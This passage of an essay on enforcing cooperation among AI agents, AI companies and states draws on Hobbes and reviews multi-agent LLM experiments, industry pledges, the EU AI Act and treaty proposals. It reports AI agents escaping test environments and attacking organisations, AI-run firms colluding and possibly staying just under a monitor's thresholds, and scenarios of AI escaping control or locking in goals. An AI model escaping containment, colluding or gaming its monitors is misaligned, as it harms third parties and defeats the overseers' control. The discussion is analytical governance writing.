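|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 23% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% |
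| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% |

Much of the lead that contracts had came from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma they did only slightly better than mediators and repetition, and in the trust game repetition did best. Repetition may have done badly in the public goods game because a player who defects to punish one partner also hurts the other.

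In theory, a mediator can sustain full cooperation in all four games. The shortfall came largely from the weaker models. Under mediation, GPT-4o achieved 24 percent, while each version of Gemini achieved more than 85 percent. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models got the highest payoffs for themselves, the share rose to at least 99 percent under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 percent with no mechanism.

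The poor results for reputation are surprising, because a shared record kept merchants honest in the model of medieval trade. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Cooperation fell further when agents saw a longer chain of records, although in theory they need that chain to tell a cheat from someone who defected to punish a cheat. The agents had to interpret these raw histories on their own. A public verdict like the medieval judge's, which every merchant could read in the same way, might have helped them, but the study did not test one.

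The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on them, and usually signed the winning contract. This was easier than the costly punishment that self-governing agents had failed to propose, because enforcement was free and perfect. The software added every contract payment to the scores, so no agent could refuse to pay, hide its move or disappear. The 80 percent result therefore shows what agents can do with a flawless enforcer, but it is little evidence of how to get one.

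Even perfect enforcement did not stop agents from agreeing to bad contracts. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs.

### An enforcer that breaks up cooperation

Sometimes an enforcer should stop agents from cooperating. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two firms run by AI agents repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could divide the market by each specialising in one product. For the firms, this is cooperation in a social dilemma, but it harms their customers.

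The researchers ran 90 markets with no rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and 90 with an automated enforcer. The enforcer checked public production figures against fixed thresholds for concentration, specialisation and firms moving in step. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profits, and could finally suspend a firm from the market. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced their fines.

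Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of markets with no rules, 44 percent with the written ban and 5.6 percent with the enforcer. The ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. This fits Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words, although the firms had never agreed to the ban. Ostrom's subjects mostly kept promises they had made to each other, even when nobody could fine them.

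The threat of fines may not have caused the whole improvement. The enforcer issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 markets, so the firms often offended despite the threat. The enforcer also told firms every round where they stood and how to recover, while the written ban never changed, and this feedback may have helped by itself. The measure of collusion is also weak because it was based on concentration and specialisation, two of the things the enforcer watched. Firms that learned to stay just under the thresholds would look competitive, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

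Hobbes gave his sovereign a similar task. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he treats most private leagues among subjects as unnecessary and suspect, because the commonwealth is already a league of all subjects. The danger is that whoever writes the enforcer's rules also decides which kinds of cooperation are offences.

### Taking back the catch

Fines do not deter an agent that ignores them. *Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a simulated fishery in which one greedy agent wiped out the fish within two or three rounds, despite social pressure. When a majority vote could return the offender's catch to the water immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the greedy agent or returning its catch later worked less well, perhaps because a stock so close to collapse needs the fish back right away.

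Restitution works even if the offender doesn't fear the penalty or remember it, so the objection that AI agents have nothing at stake doesn't apply. But the harm must be reversible. An enforcer can restore simulated fish or return an unspent payment, but it cannot undo a data leak.

Leaders without the power to punish can help agents who are willing to cooperate. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, candidates proposed plans for a shared resource, the group elected a leader from among them, and each agent then chose its harvest in private. The leader saw what everyone had taken and reported on it, truthfully or not. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare score by 55 percent and their survival time by 129 percent.

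The stag hunt offers an explanation. Agents who want to cooperate but doubt their partners need only some reason to expect restraint from the others, and a plan that everyone has heard gives them one. The greedy agent had no such doubts for a plan to settle. Still, two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained it by talking.

### Whom does a penalty reach?

In all these experiments, the software gave each agent a fixed identity, recorded its moves correctly and applied any penalties. Outside a simulation, somebody has to arrange this.

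Excluding an AI agent for cheating may not work, because its operator can copy it or restart it under a new name. If cheating gains $5 and a new identity costs $1, an excluded cheat can buy a new identity and still be $4 ahead, so exclusion doesn't deter cheating. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy for agents with different owners in which each agent must put down a deposit when it registers. An offender can lose its deposit, and an operator needs a separate deposit for each identity.

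The deposit has to be large if the enforcer misses many offences. Suppose an agent could make $10,000 by cheating and would forfeit its whole deposit if caught. If the enforcer catches half of all cheats, the deposit must exceed $20,000. If it catches one in ten, the deposit must exceed $100,000, which would shut out many honest operators.

An enforcer must also trace harm to the right agent, which is difficult when agents pass tasks to one another. In the design by Ruan and Zhang, an agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates its work, so that it cannot rewrite the log afterwards. For valuable tasks, several agents repeat the work and compare results. This check is much less useful if the agents all run on the same model. Two checkers that each catch 80 percent of faults will together miss 4 percent if their errors are independent, but two copies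 that miss the same faults will still miss 20 percent.

Even a correct penalty may not change an agent's behavior. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, notes that some agents keep no memory between tasks and that disapproval has little effect on them. It therefore combines deterrence with containment. Suspending an agent's privileges limits the damage whether or not the agent responds, and in serious cases the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix the fault. The firms in the market experiment responded to fines, but the researchers had given them lasting notes and reminded them of their status every round.

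The alternative is to penalise the owner, who remembers the loss and cannot start again as a fresh copy. Ruan and Zhang would tie every agent, and any agent it creates, to a responsible person whose deposit is at risk. Owners would then have a reason to supervise their agents, or not to deploy ones they cannot control. This does not stop an owner who is willing to lose the deposit. Ruan and Zhang concede that such a person could continue until caught.

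### The sword without the sovereign

Their system would run on smart contracts, programs that automatically carry out an agreement's terms. These usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which sets out the same model of government, quotes Hobbes on covenants and the sword and argues that smart contracts can enforce rules without a sovereign third party.

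The claim is right about deposits. Once an agent has locked money into a smart contract, the program can transfer it without a court or the police. Hobbes worried that the party who performs second might not keep its promise, but that party cannot withhold money it no longer controls.

But the program can seize only what the parties have locked into it, and someone still has to judge whether an agent did its work properly. *Hercule* (2021), a proposal for more flexible blockchain contracts, points out that automation fails wherever a decision needs human insight. It adds that when the program defines the agreement, nobody has recourse if the program does something its makers never intended.

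Its example is the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the fund's code to drain tens of millions of dollars, and most of Ethereum's participants then adopted an altered ledger that returned the money. The people who maintained the ledger had final authority, and that authority depended on each of them expecting the others to accept the change.

Ruan and Zhang's design also relies on people as well as code. People write the basic rules, which agents cannot change, and a human panel with a quorum of at least five can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the constitution. Hobbes would call a body with those powers a sovereign. Locke might find it better restrained than most sovereigns, since its members are barred from judging cases involving their own agents, and a two-thirds majority can take a member's deposit.

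The designers calculate that bribing enough of the panel would cost 67 to 80 percent of the value at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. That conclusion holds only if a corrupt panel could not give the briber more than the bribes cost. They accept that the system has no defence left if the panel is corrupt and most agents are hostile.

Automatic enforcement also has to be funded, and it can apply only the laws that agents are willing to pass. Under the default settings, the system takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700, so its human overseers would have to change the settings to keep it solvent. In the fishery where approved laws ran as code, Rehm found that self-government raised the survival rate of intact communities by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish for everyone.

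Ruan and Zhang set out a test with 200 agents, 15 percent of them adversarial, but leave a full test against attackers to a later paper. Their design also relies on a sovereign outside the system. The design penalizes owners because they have legal standing, which connects the agents' economy to existing courts. If an owner causes more harm than his deposit covers, his victims will need a state to collect the rest.

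## Could an enforcer hold AI companies and governments to their agreements?

States already make companies keep their contracts, so Hobbes's remedy is more readily available for AI companies than for governments. A state could hold companies to a promise to develop AI cautiously, or impose the same duties on companies that made no such promise. How much force this would take depends on how much the companies could gain by being less cautious.

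### When a race is a dilemma

A company can test a new model for longer, or release it early and win customers from more careful rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe this as a collective action problem. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, have little to gain by defecting and lose little if a rival defects.

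How dangerous rushing is also matters. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, and suppose that rushing can also cause a disaster that lowers each company's payoff by 20. In the first column below, the chance of disaster is 2 percent if one company rushes and 4 percent if both do. In the second, it is 10 percent if one rushes and 12 percent if both do.

| One company's expected payoff | Small danger | Large danger |
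|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 2 | 2 |
| It rushes alone | 2.6 | 1 |
| It is careful while its rival rushes | −0.4 | −2 |
| Both rush | 0.2 | −1.4 |

When the danger is small, a company gains 0.6 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. This is a social dilemma, and only an expected penalty above 0.6 will stop the rushing. When the danger is large, a company prefers to be careful if its rival is careful too. But if the rival is rushing, most of the danger already exists, and a company that holds back mainly loses its market. This is an assurance game, in which a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 37.5 percent likely to be careful too. Inspections that reassured each company about the other could be enough, without fines.

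Companies may also disagree about the danger. A company that puts the risk at 2 percent will rush whatever its rivals do, and a rival that puts it at 10 percent will then rush too, out of the distrust that Hobbes called diffidence. A pledge can reassure the more worried company only if something restrains the other.

A state can impose that restraint. It can demand documents, fine offenders, take products off the market and bind companies that never signed an agreement. It can also allow rivals to slow down together, which competition law might otherwise treat as collusion.

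### A pledge and a law

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. The vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

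In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

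The European Union's AI Act legally binds any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on such models, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

| | White House Accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
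| **Who is covered** | Six signatories | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| **Who looks for breaches** | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The AI Office |
| **Who decides** | A committee of the company's board reviews compliance | The European Commission |
| **Penalty** | None | A fine, or restriction or recall of the model |
| **Position in early December 2026** | First deadlines approaching | Information requests sent; formal investigations reportedly in preparation |

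The first serious test of the law concerns AI agents that escaped from testing environments. OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission sent both companies questions in October and could open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

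The fines may be too small to deter the largest companies. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion could lose at most $1.5 billion. If the AI Office proved one breach in four, the expected fine would be at most $375 million, and the company would still profit from any breach worth more than that. By comparison, the journalist Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

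Losing the European market would hurt a company far more. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall would also hurt the European businesses that use the model, so a company might doubt that the Commission would order one.

Detection is another weakness. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* points out that the most demanding duties depend on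 companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The Accord is an even weaker means of enforcement, because a company can replace an auditor who finds too many problems. It could still help companies in an assurance game if they could see credible audits of one another. The American government can coerce companies when it wants to. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the Center for American Progress says forced their removal from public access. But the Accord includes no commitment to use such powers against a signatory that breaks its word.

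### Will the state keep up?

Both arrangements assume that governments will remain strong enough to control AI companies. The economist Samuel Hammond questions this in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He reads Hobbes's case for a sovereign as an argument about the harm people do to each other. When technology gives individuals more power, they have more ways to harm each other, and society tends towards either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

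Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society because the private sector adopts it faster and constitutional rights stop the state from using it as freely as companies can. For example, if AI produced an almost perfect lie detector, the American government could not force an accused person to take the test, because the Constitution protects people from incriminating themselves, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. Hammond fears that governments will either lose control or try to recover it by totalitarian means. He urges them to adopt AI themselves and rebuild their institutions around it.

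One reply draws on his own essay, which cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. They found that railways and telegraphs helped the federal bureaucracy grow by making distant officials easier to monitor. AI could likewise help a small agency read company records or test models. Governments also have to watch only a few frontier companies, which depend on large data centres that are hard to hide.

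The reply is more convincing about legal power than about expertise. An official can order a company to withdraw a model without understanding it, but must understand it to judge the company's safety claims. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that effective oversight of agents needs technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. Hammond's prediction is therefore most worrying where a regulator must rely on the companies to tell it what their systems can do.

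### Sovereigns without a sovereign

A government that restrains its own companies may fear that foreign rivals will overtake them. Hobbes's remedy is a sovereign with power over all parties, but governments have no such sovereign above them. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he describes kings as living "in the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other. But he adds that this posture upholds the industry of their subjects, so it does not lead to the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

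Hobbes did not demand a world sovereign, partly because states can guard their borders while their people farm and trade, whereas a lone individual is vulnerable while asleep. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that nuclear weapons had weakened this distinction between states and individuals, since they let states destroy each other much as Hobbes's individuals could.

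Advanced AI could further weaken Hobbes's point. If a rushed system escapes human control, a border offers little protection, and the harm comes from the industry that the rivalry encourages. A state that gained a decisive lead might also be able to disarm the others. But competition in AI has so far brought people useful products as well as risks, so Hobbes's remark still describes much of the present. It fails if the worst outcomes are likely enough to outweigh those benefits. Whether they are is the main factual dispute between people who want a strong international enforcer and people who don't.

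### A world authority

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI, but it must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that some future technology might let small groups cause mass destruction, and that civilisation might then need much stronger policing and global governance to survive.

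A singleton would solve the problem in Hobbes's way, because no state could escape its power. But to create one, either the great powers would have to give up their means of resisting it before they knew how it would behave, or one of them would have to conquer the rest. Locke's objection is also unusually strong here, because subjects of a world government would have nowhere to flee.

### A treaty with inspections

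Treaties provide for weaker enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft, would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. States would report their own large stocks of AI chips and negotiate later over an agency to verify the reports. Disputes would be settled by negotiation or other peaceful means, so the treaty would be what Hobbes called a covenant without the sword, an agreement with no power to enforce it.

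*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes something closer to an enforcer backed by force. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, and would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that could make the cap useless. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

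Detection relies mainly on chips. Members must move clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. This low limit makes sense because 16 such chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would need about five years to reach the cap. The coalition's technical body tracks the chips, verifies their use, and can inspect suspicious sites, drawing on intelligence from member states.

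The technical body can investigate, but it has no army. Member governments decide whether to punish. They start with measures such as sanctions and can sabotage or attack the facilities as a last resort. The draft therefore resembles Hadfield and Weingast's model of legal order, in which a central body classifies offences and the members punish them.

That could work against a small country or a private company. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other members would have to risk war with a nuclear power, and each would prefer that another member take that risk. The cap would also need frequent revision. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years the cap would have to be a ninth of its original level to block the same systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not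 yet exist.

### A club

A club of countries can put pressure on non-members without their consent. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether countries regulate AI to an agreed standard. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export chips and other AI inputs to them. A country would have a reason to join if exclusion cost it more than compliance.

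Cutting off trade with countries outside the club resembles the medieval judge's sanction of exclusion, but customs officers would enforce it. The members must control something outsiders need and resist the temptation to sell it to them. Advanced chips are suitable because few companies can make them, but every restriction gives the excluded country a reason to build its own. The club's main weakness is that its most powerful members are the hardest to exclude. If the leading AI power stopped complying, cutting off trade might hurt the other members more than it hurt that country.

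### Deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect states to enforce limits without any agreement. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance because it would see the bid as a threat to its survival. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because each side would expect this response, neither would make such a bid. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

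This arrangement would be self-enforcing, so it would avoid the cost of an enforcer and the danger of an all-powerful one. It would work only if each side could notice a dangerous project in time and stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to make their red lines clear and to build data centres away from cities.

Detection is harder than it was for missiles. Radar can detect a launch, but the step from a useful research assistant to a system that can rapidly improve itself may happen inside an ordinary data centre. A state may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or attack a rival that has done nothing forbidden if it acts on weak evidence. Deterrence also gives a confident developer a reason to hide or disperse its work, which makes both mistakes more likely.

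### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

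An enforceable agreement is still far off. Even Bessent's version does not define how much human involvement counts. An officer who approves a machine's every suggestion within a second is involved in some sense, and a foreign inspector watching a strike could not tell whether anyone had approved it. Nobody is assigned to detect a breach, and there is no penalty for one. Scher and colleagues chose chips as the thing to monitor because an inspector can at least count them.

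The talks may still have some value. Discussion alone greatly increased cooperation in Ostrom's experiments, though her subjects met repeatedly and saw the results of every round. A shared aim could help both governments settle on caution if they fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other, but a statement of good intentions will not change anything if either thinks it can win the race safely. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing a broader agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

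### AI as the enforcer

AI might eventually provide the enforcer that states lack. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether parties to a treaty could entrust its enforcement to machines designed for that purpose. The parties could examine and test such a machine's code together before giving it power, which is an advantage over human inspectors, whose minds nobody can examine.

An AI inspector could also protect secrets better than a human one. Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors may pass on what they learn. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests AI verifiers that would check whether a project respects its limits without revealing its code or classified material. A verifier could read everything, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then erase what it had read.

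To punish violators as well as inspect them, a treaty enforcer would need control over something valuable, as a smart contract has. AI chips could be made to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence, which the enforcer would withhold from a violator. This would be far less dangerous than giving the enforcer weapons, but a state could escape the penalty by secretly making chips that don't need a licence.

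The parties would also need to know that the system would behave as it had in testing once it became the enforcer. The agents that escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 give reason to doubt that anyone can yet promise this. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises a further problem for authorities far more intelligent than the people they govern. Accountability, correction and the right to contest decisions normally serve as separate safeguards, but they all depend on people being able to understand and oversee the authority. If people cannot do that, all three safeguards weaken together.

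A successful enforcer would create a new danger, because its goals could become fixed for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do what humans can do, would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. Human regimes change because rulers die, successors disagree and officials stop obeying. Software can be copied exactly, so the institution could keep backups, compare copies to catch errors and restore any that had drifted from the original goals. According to the paper, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for millions of years or longer.

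They present this as technically feasible, not as inevitable or always bad. A permanent ban on a terrible weapon might be welcome. But a permanent enforcer would also preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote its instructions, and if one government controlled the enforcer, it could keep that government in power.

The parties could give the enforcer a narrow task and an expiry date. But they would face the original commitment problem again at each renewal, and a state that expected to win a race might let the agreement lapse. Requiring unanimous consent to shut the enforcer down would prevent that, but it would also let any state that benefited from the enforcer keep it running forever.
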